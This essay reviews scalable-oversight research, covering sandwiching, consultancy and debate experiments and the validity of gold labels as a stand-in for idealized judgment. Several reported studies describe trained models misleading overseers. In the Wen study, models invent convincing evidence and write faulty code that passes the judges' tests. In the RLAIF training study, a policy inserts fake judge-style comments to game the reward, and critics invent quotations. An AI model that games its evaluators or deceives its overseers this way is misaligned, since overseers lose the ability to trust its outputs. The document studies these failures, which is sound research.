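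They then hired 35 readers through the freelancing site Upwork and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering. Both groups judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. The false approval rate in the table is how often they accepted a wrong output, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

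| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while the share of correct outputs barely changed, so without the answer key the higher ratings would have looked like progress. With the first reward, readers choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

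Wen and colleagues checked whether the judges had put in less effort. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the judges in each case, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. When the researchers trained models on the oracle reward, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the problem was in the approval signal rather than the training method itself.

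The judges' comments and the outputs suggest how the models did it. The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented or selected more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on running tests. Its faulty programs often passed every test the judges wrote, typically three to five, while the earlier model's usually failed the first.

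These results come from models with seven billion parameters and judges working under short time limits, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the judges' ability. More time might have closed some of the gap. The QuALITY labels come from unhurried readers who had never seen the model's arguments, so the experiment does not show how well an unhurried reader would resist those arguments. An idealized judge in an oversight protocol would have to do this.

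### Confirmation bias

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two obvious remedies, more time and access to outside sources. They first reanalyzed conversations from the 2022 experiment to learn why its participants had done so well. On MMLU, participants had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. The gap was larger in a second dataset from the same researchers, at 3.6 and 5.8 messages. Difficult questions probably led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not mean that questioning the model did harm, but it does count against the idea that careful cross-examination produced most of the gains.

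Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. On a hypothetical test of 100 four-choice questions, someone who knows 40 answers and guesses the others would score about 55. If they took the model's answer on the other 60, and it was right on 60% of those, they would score 76 without catching any of its mistakes. People in the experiment averaged 57.2% on MMLU without the model and 75.4% with it. The same strategy would help less as models improve, because people would know fewer things that the model does not. On QuALITY, the number of messages was not clearly related to accuracy, so something else may have helped there.

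Their first study used questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants knew it was right most of the time. They gave an initial answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked without consulting anything else, and answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options. The researchers also promised some participants a bonus if an AI system that copied their questioning strategy became more accurate, but this made no significant difference.

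Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterward, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its original answer. Those who had read arguments for both sides scored 73% and those who had not scored 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reading both sides did help when the model's original answer was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

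There were 192 such cases, one for each participant, and participants found the right answer in 72 of them (38%), fewer than they would have by guessing. All 72 count equally when scored against the answer key, but Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations and found differences in how participants got there. In 20, the model had changed its position and argued for the right answer, so the participant had no error to catch. In 40, the participant had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from the model's replies, or both.

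In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. Domain experts helped adapt the questions and verified the answers. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each option, read an answer from the more capable GPT-4, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools and gave a final estimate. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. One group also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

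The two groups were almost equally accurate, at 73% with the guiding questions and 74% without them. After about 16 hours of research each, participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. In the first wave of 67 participants, the group with guiding questions did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

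Recchia and colleagues were most concerned that participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave. The researchers call the effect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports existing beliefs. They suggest that participants became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any one of its claims.

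The study does not fully isolate the bias, because a plausible wrong answer to a hard question can also have real evidence in its favor. A small group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%. This group might have done better if reading the model's answer had seriously distorted people's research. But their scores ranged widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

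Both studies use open consultancy as the comparison, in which the adviser argues for the answer it chooses. This is harder to beat than consultancy with an assigned side, because a judge who accepts everything the adviser says already gets good accuracy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser.

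### Hiding the model's verdict

Later in 2025, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a better result by giving people less assistance. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people and an AI system checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI checker, which could search the web, agreed with the gold labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters and 80.6% for the majority answer of several raters.

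The researchers ran the AI checker 50 times on each sentence and took the share of runs that gave the most common rating as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the human raters' majority answer was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the raters the search results and excerpts the checker found, but not its reasoning or verdict, raised it to 91.3%. When the checker also displayed its verdict and confidence, the raters relied on it too much. As the raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and help that pushed them toward an answer made them less accurate.

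This fits the second study by Recchia and colleagues, whose participants always saw the model's verdict before they began their research. The finding is also narrower, because the help was for sentences on which the AI was already unsure, and mistakes an AI made confidently would not have been sent to anyone.

The study by Jain and colleagues is set up much like a sandwiching experiment, with ordinary raters at the bottom, the AI checker above them, and gold labels from what they describe as high-quality human raters. They had people rate single sentences instead of whole responses because reliable gold labels were easier to collect that way, and they counted "Disputed" ratings as "Inaccurate" so that every sentence had one of two answers. This scoring would miss a response that misleads by leaving something out, even if each sentence is accurate.

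### What the missing experts would have added

In all of these experiments, the answer key showed problems that the judges could not have seen for themselves. Participants were certain of wrong answers, approval rose without any gain in correctness, and hours of research added confidence but no accuracy. Researchers could detect these problems without an expert present, as long as they had answers that the judges did not, but they could not learn the causes from the key.

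In their second study, Recchia and colleagues asked specialists to rate the guiding questions that GPT-4 had written. The specialists thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. This is a plausible reason why the guidance had not improved accuracy. From the ratings, a researcher running the outer loop would know to improve the questions before giving up on the method.

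Experts could also have judged how much each failure mattered. The outer loop should end with an estimate of harm, but judge accuracy counts a wrong answer about a drug interaction the same as one about a historical date. Experts could also have assessed work that has no list of answer options, such as the medical advice in Cotra's example. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a study of non-experts writing software requirements, uses expert assessment for such work. For tasks that exceed any one expert's ability, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes estimating an AI system's performance from weaker human labels.

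Bringing experts back also has a drawback. In sandwiching, the experts review the model's behavior after the participants have finished, so they see its answers before reaching their own verdict. The people who wrote MMLU's exam questions and the readers who labeled QuALITY never saw the answers their labels would be used to score. The clinician who agreed with GPT-4's medical answers less often after a warning about them saw the answers before judging them, as a sandwiching expert does.

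## Debate experiments scored against a known answer

In a sandwiching experiment, researchers don't need the answer key until the end, when they count how many verdicts match it, but in a debate experiment they usually need it before the debate starts. In a 2023 debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read, and the researchers used the gold labels in three ways.

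They used them to select questions on which unhurried readers had agreed, to assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, and to score the judges. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's final score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the gold label and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stopped at once and gave each answer 50% would score −1. The small deduction for each round discouraged judges from waiting until the debaters had quoted most of the story.

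Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer, so debaters gained by persuading the judge whether or not they were right. An AI system trained through debate would have the same incentive. Researchers need the gold labels to tell whether the more persuasive side was also right.

Several later experiments still use labels for scoring but no longer use them to assign sides, because an overseer who knew which answer was right would not need a debate. How much we can infer about idealized judgment from a good score depends largely on what the judge lacked, since a judge who has not read a story can read it, but one who cannot follow a proof may never be able to.

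### Judges who have not seen the text

The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues was an early test with hidden information. They ran versions in which the judge saw six pixels or only four, and in the four-pixel version debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. They note that this kind of design works only if what the debaters reveal cannot be a lie. For example, debating whether a coin landed heads is not useful if the coin stays hidden.

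Michael and colleagues used quotations from a story as evidence instead of pixels. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, up to 250 of them quoted from the story, and the judge's screen marked the quotations as verbatim. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had tried one- and two-turn debates on the same dataset, QuALITY, without significantly improving judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide how long to continue and recruited stronger debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The researchers also ran sessions in which GPT-4 argued, but the judges were always people.

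| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 on both sides (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 alone (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The ten-point difference between the two human conditions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates between people were also the only sessions in which the average judge scored above −1, the score for giving up immediately.

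With GPT-4 there was no detectable difference between debate and consultancy. Two reasons are that GPT-4 quoted the story less than half as much as people did and that it lied badly. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who caught the model in a clumsy lie could tell which side it had to defend. A judge who reasons this way matches the gold label by working out how the experimenters set up the session, which would not help outside the experiment.

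The idealized judge for these questions is someone who has read the story. Julian Michael calls this reader the expert in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, and says the hope is that a judge who has not read the story can perform as well. QuALITY's labels come from people who have read the story, so they are a close proxy for what an informed judge would conclude. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings of the labels to estimate that the highest accuracy anyone could expect was about 92.5%, which is 8.5 points above human debate. They add that the true ceiling may be higher, because a reader can sometimes guess the intended answer while disagreeing with it.

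The judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story before reaching their verdicts, so debate did well at finding the relevant passages. It is less clear whether debate improved the judges' reasoning, because in 91% of debates the judge's starting probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%, which left little prior opinion to correct. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test judges who had strong views or were prone to confirmation bias.

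They analyzed the debates that judges got wrong and found that missing information was only part of the problem. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, in 29% the other debater exploited a false intuition, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round. The categories overlap, and 13% of the errors involved a faulty question. A better-informed judge could still be inattentive or hasty, so some of these errors were failures of judgment.

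Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters on QuALITY, and both people and weaker models as judges. Debate helped both kinds of judge, and judges became more accurate when the researchers optimized the debaters to be persuasive. This matters because training a system to win debates will make it more persuasive. In a few other tests, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. When that judge was the same model as the debaters, debate did no better than asking the judge the question directly.

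In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested how far these results extend, using three hidden-text tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. Every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering without the text. But all four judges did best when they read the article and answered alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model uses information best when it gets it directly.

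This comparison is possible because an experimenter can inform the judge by handing over the article. It shows that debate recovers part of what the judge lost by not reading it. A practical oversight method would be useful when nobody can read the material, for example because it is too long. The experiments support using debate in such cases, as long as the judge could have understood the material.

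### Judges who lack the skill

Kenton and colleagues used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in two forms. In one, only the debaters had an article explaining the answer. In the other, there was no article, and the judge saw the same question and answer options as the debaters but knew less science and reasoned less well. An experimenter can't remove that disadvantage by giving the judge more material, so there is no informed version of the same judge to compare with. The gold label is the only evidence of what such a judge would conclude.

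They ran five text-only tasks of this kind, covering mathematics, logic, general knowledge and science, and one task with images. Debate again beat consultancy. The comparison with judges who answered without help was much less favorable:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than without it.
- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro did about the same.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did worse on the text-only tasks.

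Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges because they were weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. They interpret these judges' results as showing little or no benefit from debate over having the judge answer directly, and they suspect that consultancy with assigned sides is an easy baseline to beat. They see some reason for optimism because developers mostly train models to answer questions, so the models may be unfamiliar with judging debates.

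The researchers then stopped using the labels to assign sides. They compared open consultancy, where the adviser picks its own side, with a new protocol, open debate, where one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other opposes it. The model's own choice was right on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. Judges in open consultancy tended to accept the adviser's answer whether it was right or wrong. Judges in open debate rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones, and on the hidden-text tasks they were less accurate overall than judges in open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues think that noticing when a stronger model is wrong is perhaps what matters most for training, and judges did this better in open debate.

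Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further and assigned no sides. A proposer model writes a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees. The two argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge, which sees the full problem and the solution from the start, decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The gold labels came from test cases for the programming problems and hidden target grids for the puzzles.

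Elasky and colleagues reported macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy, because a judge who approved every solution would have high accuracy whenever most solutions were right. Macro-F1 measures separately how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions, then averages the two scores. The table shows how many points debate added compared with open consultancy, and how often each model solved the tasks alone.

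| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

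The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt but remained significant. In the three pairs that benefited, the gains came largely from wrong solutions, which judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points less often with a critic than without one. Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and further argument changed very few verdicts.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize what the critic had said. The researchers also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% when a critic took part.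 By that measure, most of its correct verdicts in debates matched the gold label without the judge having verified the solution. An idealized judge would have to do better than this, and comparing verdicts with the gold labels would not be enough to detect the difference.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A June 2026 update to their post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds a mathematics setting and describes the result as a threshold in judge capability above which debate helps. Irving and Askell had expected such a threshold in 2019, based on intuition.

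The researchers recommend that anyone planning to use debate for training first check whether the critic outperforms the judge on that kind of task. This check requires gold labels. Their long-term aim is to reward good work in areas such as research ideas and experimental design, where gold labels would be hard to get. They call the extension to such tasks a hypothesis.

### Judges who start from a belief

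An idealized judge must also be free of bias, and giving a judge more information or skill does not guarantee this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who begin with a mistaken belief. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion. For each, they wrote a true and a false general claim, and ten pairs of specific statements for debaters to defend. In one pair, the true statement is that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, set a record of 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false one is that it never produced plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place.

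The researchers recruited 507 people across five conditions and balanced each so that about half the participants held the false general belief. In the main debate condition, participants chose between the two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy condition, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

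The final accuracy of 57.6% is still low. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that size 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that debate moved people toward the gold label and weaker evidence that it left them well informed. Two further results suggest ways to get more accurate answers from such judges. Participants who had read a debate and were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all who had read one. Combining several judges' answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

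In another condition, participants read a debate on one statement and then answered a different question about the same development. If they had learned something about the subject, they should have done better on the new question too. They scored 58.4%, nearly the same as participants questioned on the debated statement, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the score was not significantly above chance, and the difference between the two groups could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. Such transfer would be good evidence of informed judgment, so it deserves a larger test.

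Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. Most of the larger models already had the knowledge to answer, scoring between 85% and 93% before any debate, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Three small open models all became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterward. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved under the same instruction, from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers also told judges to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so it is unclear how much these changes reflect belief and how much they reflect each model's interpretation of a conflicting prompt.

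Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps judges most when it gives them information they lack, and less when they would have to give up a belief they already hold. This would explain why the people in their study improved and most of the models did not. It would also mean that the human result is closer to the hidden-text experiments than it first appears, since people easily drop a mistaken impression of an unfamiliar technology once someone gives them the facts.

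Stronger biases would be a harder test, but the researchers point out that subjects on which people hold strong beliefs, such as politically polarized ones, often have no objective truth to score against. Their labels also have less authority than those in the other experiments. They took the true statements from reliable sources such as NASA and wrote the false ones themselves, and no domain expert checked them.

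### Measuring the reward for honesty

Judge accuracy can also be a misleading measure of a protocol. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary protocol, OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the answer an AI system picks. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who trusted it completely would be more than 90% accurate without overseeing anything.

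They propose measuring how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The experimenter runs the protocol once with the system arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one, and each time records the probability the judge gives to the answer the system defended. Calling these probabilities *p*(true) and *p*(false), the agent score difference is

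ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. The system does better by telling the truth when the difference is positive and by lying when it is negative. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero even if the system behaves well.

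In consultancy, the two probabilities come from separate runs and need not add up to 1, so the agent score difference adds information beyond judge accuracy. In a debate between identical models that speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the system takes. The probabilities therefore add up to 1, and the agent score difference becomes another measure of judge accuracy.

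Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 mathematics questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In some runs the stronger models could use a calculator, but the judge could not. Debate gave truth the largest advantage. Consultancy gave it a smaller advantage than a baseline in which the judge answered alone and the system earned its score by agreeing with the judge. The researchers think that letting the judge question the adviser made the judge easier to manipulate. The experiment is small, and they present it as a demonstration.

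Agent score difference depends on a gold label as much as judge accuracy does, because the experimenter has to know which of the two runs was the honest one. This fits poorly with the problem the paper describes. Its introduction contrasts what a supervisor wants immediately with her "extrapolated volition", meaning what she would want if she knew more and had thought further, which is close to idealized judgment. To calculate an agent score difference on a question of value, someone would first have to work out which answer the better-informed supervisor would prefer. The researchers warn that protocols may do well in their tests only because the questions have a ground truth.

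The measure also depends on the assumption that a current model told to argue for a falsehood behaves roughly as a deceptive system would. Debate experiments with assigned sides depend on it too. One way to rely less on acting is to train models on the judge's reward and see what they learn to do.

### Training the debaters

The first attempt to train models as debaters, by Radhakrishnan in 2023, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, using QuALITY questions and a model trained by debating copies of itself. The experimenters assigned the debaters their sides, so each had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

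*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test that kept the labels out of training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's ratings replace those of people. The policy, the model being trained, was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash and worked on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favorable votes. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which wrote a short response to each solution and received the remaining share of the votes as its reward.

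During training, the researchers used the gold labels to track how often the judge's verdicts were right and how many of the policy's answers were correct. In the baseline, the reward kept rising, but the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the labels, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy had learned to add comments to its solutions that were written to look like the judge's own assessment. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. With a critic, the judge's agreement with the labels stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy did not collapse.

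At its best, the baseline policy solved 72.6% of new problems, compared with 74.7% for the debate version and 77.3% for a policy trained directly on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the small gap between the other two. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than its higher peak. Without labels, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and stop training there, so a method that holds its peak is more useful than one that peaks slightly higher and then declines.

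The critic was not especially honest. By default, the researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions and criticize only serious flaws. Early in training it often conceded, but it rarely did later, because it earned more reward by objecting. It pointed out steps the solver really had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning short, the critic invented quotations and claimed the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, though the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

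Before the researchers limited the length of the critic's responses, it won almost every exchange by writing more and more, because the judge favored long responses. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it. Kenton and colleagues describe this happening in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), where solutions became more accurate with training but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The two experiments are hard to compare directly because the problems in the Wells experiment were easier and the starting model could already solve most of them. Both suggest that a debate can train a better solver even while the critic's arguments get worse.

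That distinction limits what the mathematics results show about informed judgment. A higher score means that more of the policy's final answers were right, and an informed judge would agree with the answer key on a mathematics problem. But the score doesn't show whether the judge understood why an answer was right. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues used the labels to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that was. The critic could learn to recognize wrong solutions when trained to classify them, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge, possibly because the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent.

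Part of the difficulty is that the key records only whether the final answer is correct, so that is what the judge had to decide. Even if the critic exposes a faulty step, the answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem independently to find out. In theory, a debate spares the judge this work by narrowing the dispute to a single step that even a weak judge can check. An experimenter could score the judge on that step alone by using a key that records whether each step is sound, such as those Recchia and colleagues built.

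## The argument for letting gold labels stand for idealized judgment

To conclude from a high score on labeled questions that a protocol would bring judges close to their idealized judgment on questions without a key, researchers need an argument with five premises:

1. The question has a correct answer.
2. The gold label gives that answer.
3. An informed, reflective judge would reach the same answer.
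4. When a judge matches the labels under a protocol, this is because the protocol has brought the judge closer to informed judgment.
5. A protocol that works on labeled questions will also work on unlabeled ones.

The premises about the question, the label and the ideal judge concern the answer key, and researchers can check them one question at a time. The other two are harder to check, and even a flawless key would not settle them. One is a claim about why the judge's verdicts were right, and the other is a prediction about cases in which nobody can look up the answer.

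### Judge accuracy as a measurement

Psychologists have long faced a similar gap between a score and what they want to learn from it. Nobody can observe anxiety or hostility directly, so psychologists infer them from tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to defend such an inference. They define a construct as an attribute that researchers suppose people have and expect a test to reflect, and a test has construct validity if it measures that construct. Researchers have to investigate construct validity whenever they have no criterion they accept as fully adequate, as is the case for idealized judgment. Here, judge accuracy is the test score, and the construct is how close the judge comes to idealized judgment.

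An expert's opinion can look like an adequate criterion when it isn't one. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a certain test figure are compulsively rigid, and who compares the results with a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him rigid because, though easygoing on the whole, he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl remark that counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, and they see no reason to rank the rating above the test until someone has shown that the psychiatrist's methods measure rigidity very well. A gold label that records an expert's opinion needs the same kind of evidence.

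In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these ideas to computer science, where they found that researchers tend to conflate a construct with the procedure they use to measure it. One of their examples is software that rates teachers by changes in their students' test scores. The model assumes, among other things, that test scores fully capture how effective a teacher is. Once people call the output "teacher effectiveness", they find it hard to notice where it differs from actual effectiveness. Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to state such assumptions and test them before using the measurements. For judge accuracy, the assumptions to test are the five premises.

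### The question and its label

It is safe to assume that most questions of fact have a correct answer, but much less safe to assume this of value-laden questions, on which informed people may disagree without anyone being mistaken. The label gives the correct answer for most items in a careful dataset, though even GPQA Diamond contains a few doubtful ones.

How much a wrong label matters depends on why it is wrong. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with measurements of height. If someone measures a person many times with an unbiased ruler, the errors cancel out and the average approaches the true height. But on dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so collecting more profiles does not remove the error.

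A typing mistake that marks option C correct instead of option B narrows the measured difference between two protocols but is unlikely to reverse their order. A label based on a common misconception, however, favors judges who share the misconception, so a protocol that frees a judge from it lowers that judge's score.

### Would an ideal judge agree with today's experts?

Many labels record what experts currently think, and experts have sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the early 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomachs of ulcer patients, but many specialists doubted that it caused the disease. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. In 1994 a US National Institutes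 of Health panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium.

A sandwiching experiment on ulcers in 1975 would have taken its gold labels from specialists who recommended reducing stomach acid. A protocol would have scored well if it led lay judges to the same advice and badly if it led them to suspect an infection.

An idealized judge's conclusion in 1975 is less clear, because it depends on what Irving and Askell mean by giving the judge all the knowledge in the world. If they mean everything that anyone knew in 1975, the judge would probably have agreed with the specialists, perhaps with less confidence. Establishing what the bacterium did took biopsies, cultures and trials, and thinking for longer would not have replaced them. If they also mean facts that nobody had discovered, the judge would have known about the infection and rejected the label.

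The premise therefore holds on the modest reading of idealized judgment but not on the ambitious one. However, an idealized judge in the modest sense would have given ulcer patients the wrong treatment. The choice of reading makes little difference for most existing tests, because new research is unlikely to overturn the answer to a question about a short story's plot, and exam questions mostly cover settled material. It matters more for open research problems, where expert consensus is recent or does not exist.

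If a protocol did become more accurate than the experts, researchers would need some way to recognize it. Cronbach and Meehl describe how a measure can overtake the standard that first gave it credibility, an effect they call "bootstraps". For example, people first took the mercury thermometer seriously because its readings rose with how hot objects felt. Different observers also agreed closely on the readings, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading every time. By the time physicists had a theory that explained why mercury expands with heat, nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touch.

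Their other example is the Binet intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because children's scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would have trusted the score and looked for what was distorting the teachers' judgment or holding back the child's schoolwork. This example is less reassuring than the thermometer because the teachers may have noticed something the test left out.

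An oversight protocol could earn trust in the same way. Researchers might accept it at first because its verdicts matched expert labels, and later trust it over the experts because its verdicts were more consistent and predicted outcomes better. For ulcers, the relevant outcome would have been whether patients stayed well after taking antibiotics. Disagreement with the expert labels would not be enough to justify preferring the protocol. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two measures of the same construct correlate less than expected, a researcher cannot tell which measure is at fault, or whether the fault lies in the idea of what they measure.

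An expert can also have the facts right and still be the wrong person to compare the judge with. In the contract example from the comments on Cotra's 2021 post, the right reference is a business owner who knows contract law, not a lawyer. Suppose a supplier offers guaranteed delivery dates in exchange for the right to raise prices every year. A lawyer can tell the owner whether the clause is enforceable and how courts usually interpret it, but whether to accept it depends on how much the owner fears late deliveries and how much they could afford to pay. Even lawyers who agree unanimously on the law might recommend something different from what this owner would decide after learning it. Idealized judgment is specific to the judge, so an outside expert's answer can represent it only if the two people have the same aims or their aims don't affect the answer.

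The commenter doubted that anyone had a good way to close this gap. Owners and lawyers have had the problem for centuries, and the commenter expected the owner with legal expertise to write a much better contract than the owner and lawyer could together. A product designer who can't code has the same difficulty with an engineer, as does a home buyer with even a well-meaning mortgage salesman.

One reply proposed letting the owner study the relevant law for a year. This would usually be impractical, but an AI system might approximate it by simulating a large team of copies of the owner, each working on a small part of the problem. Paul Christiano, who helped develop debate, had already defined a person's considered judgment in a similar way, as the answer they would reach after a few days with ordinary tools and an oracle that gives their considered judgment on any other question. Every answer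 then comes from a version of the same person, which addresses the problem of differing aims.

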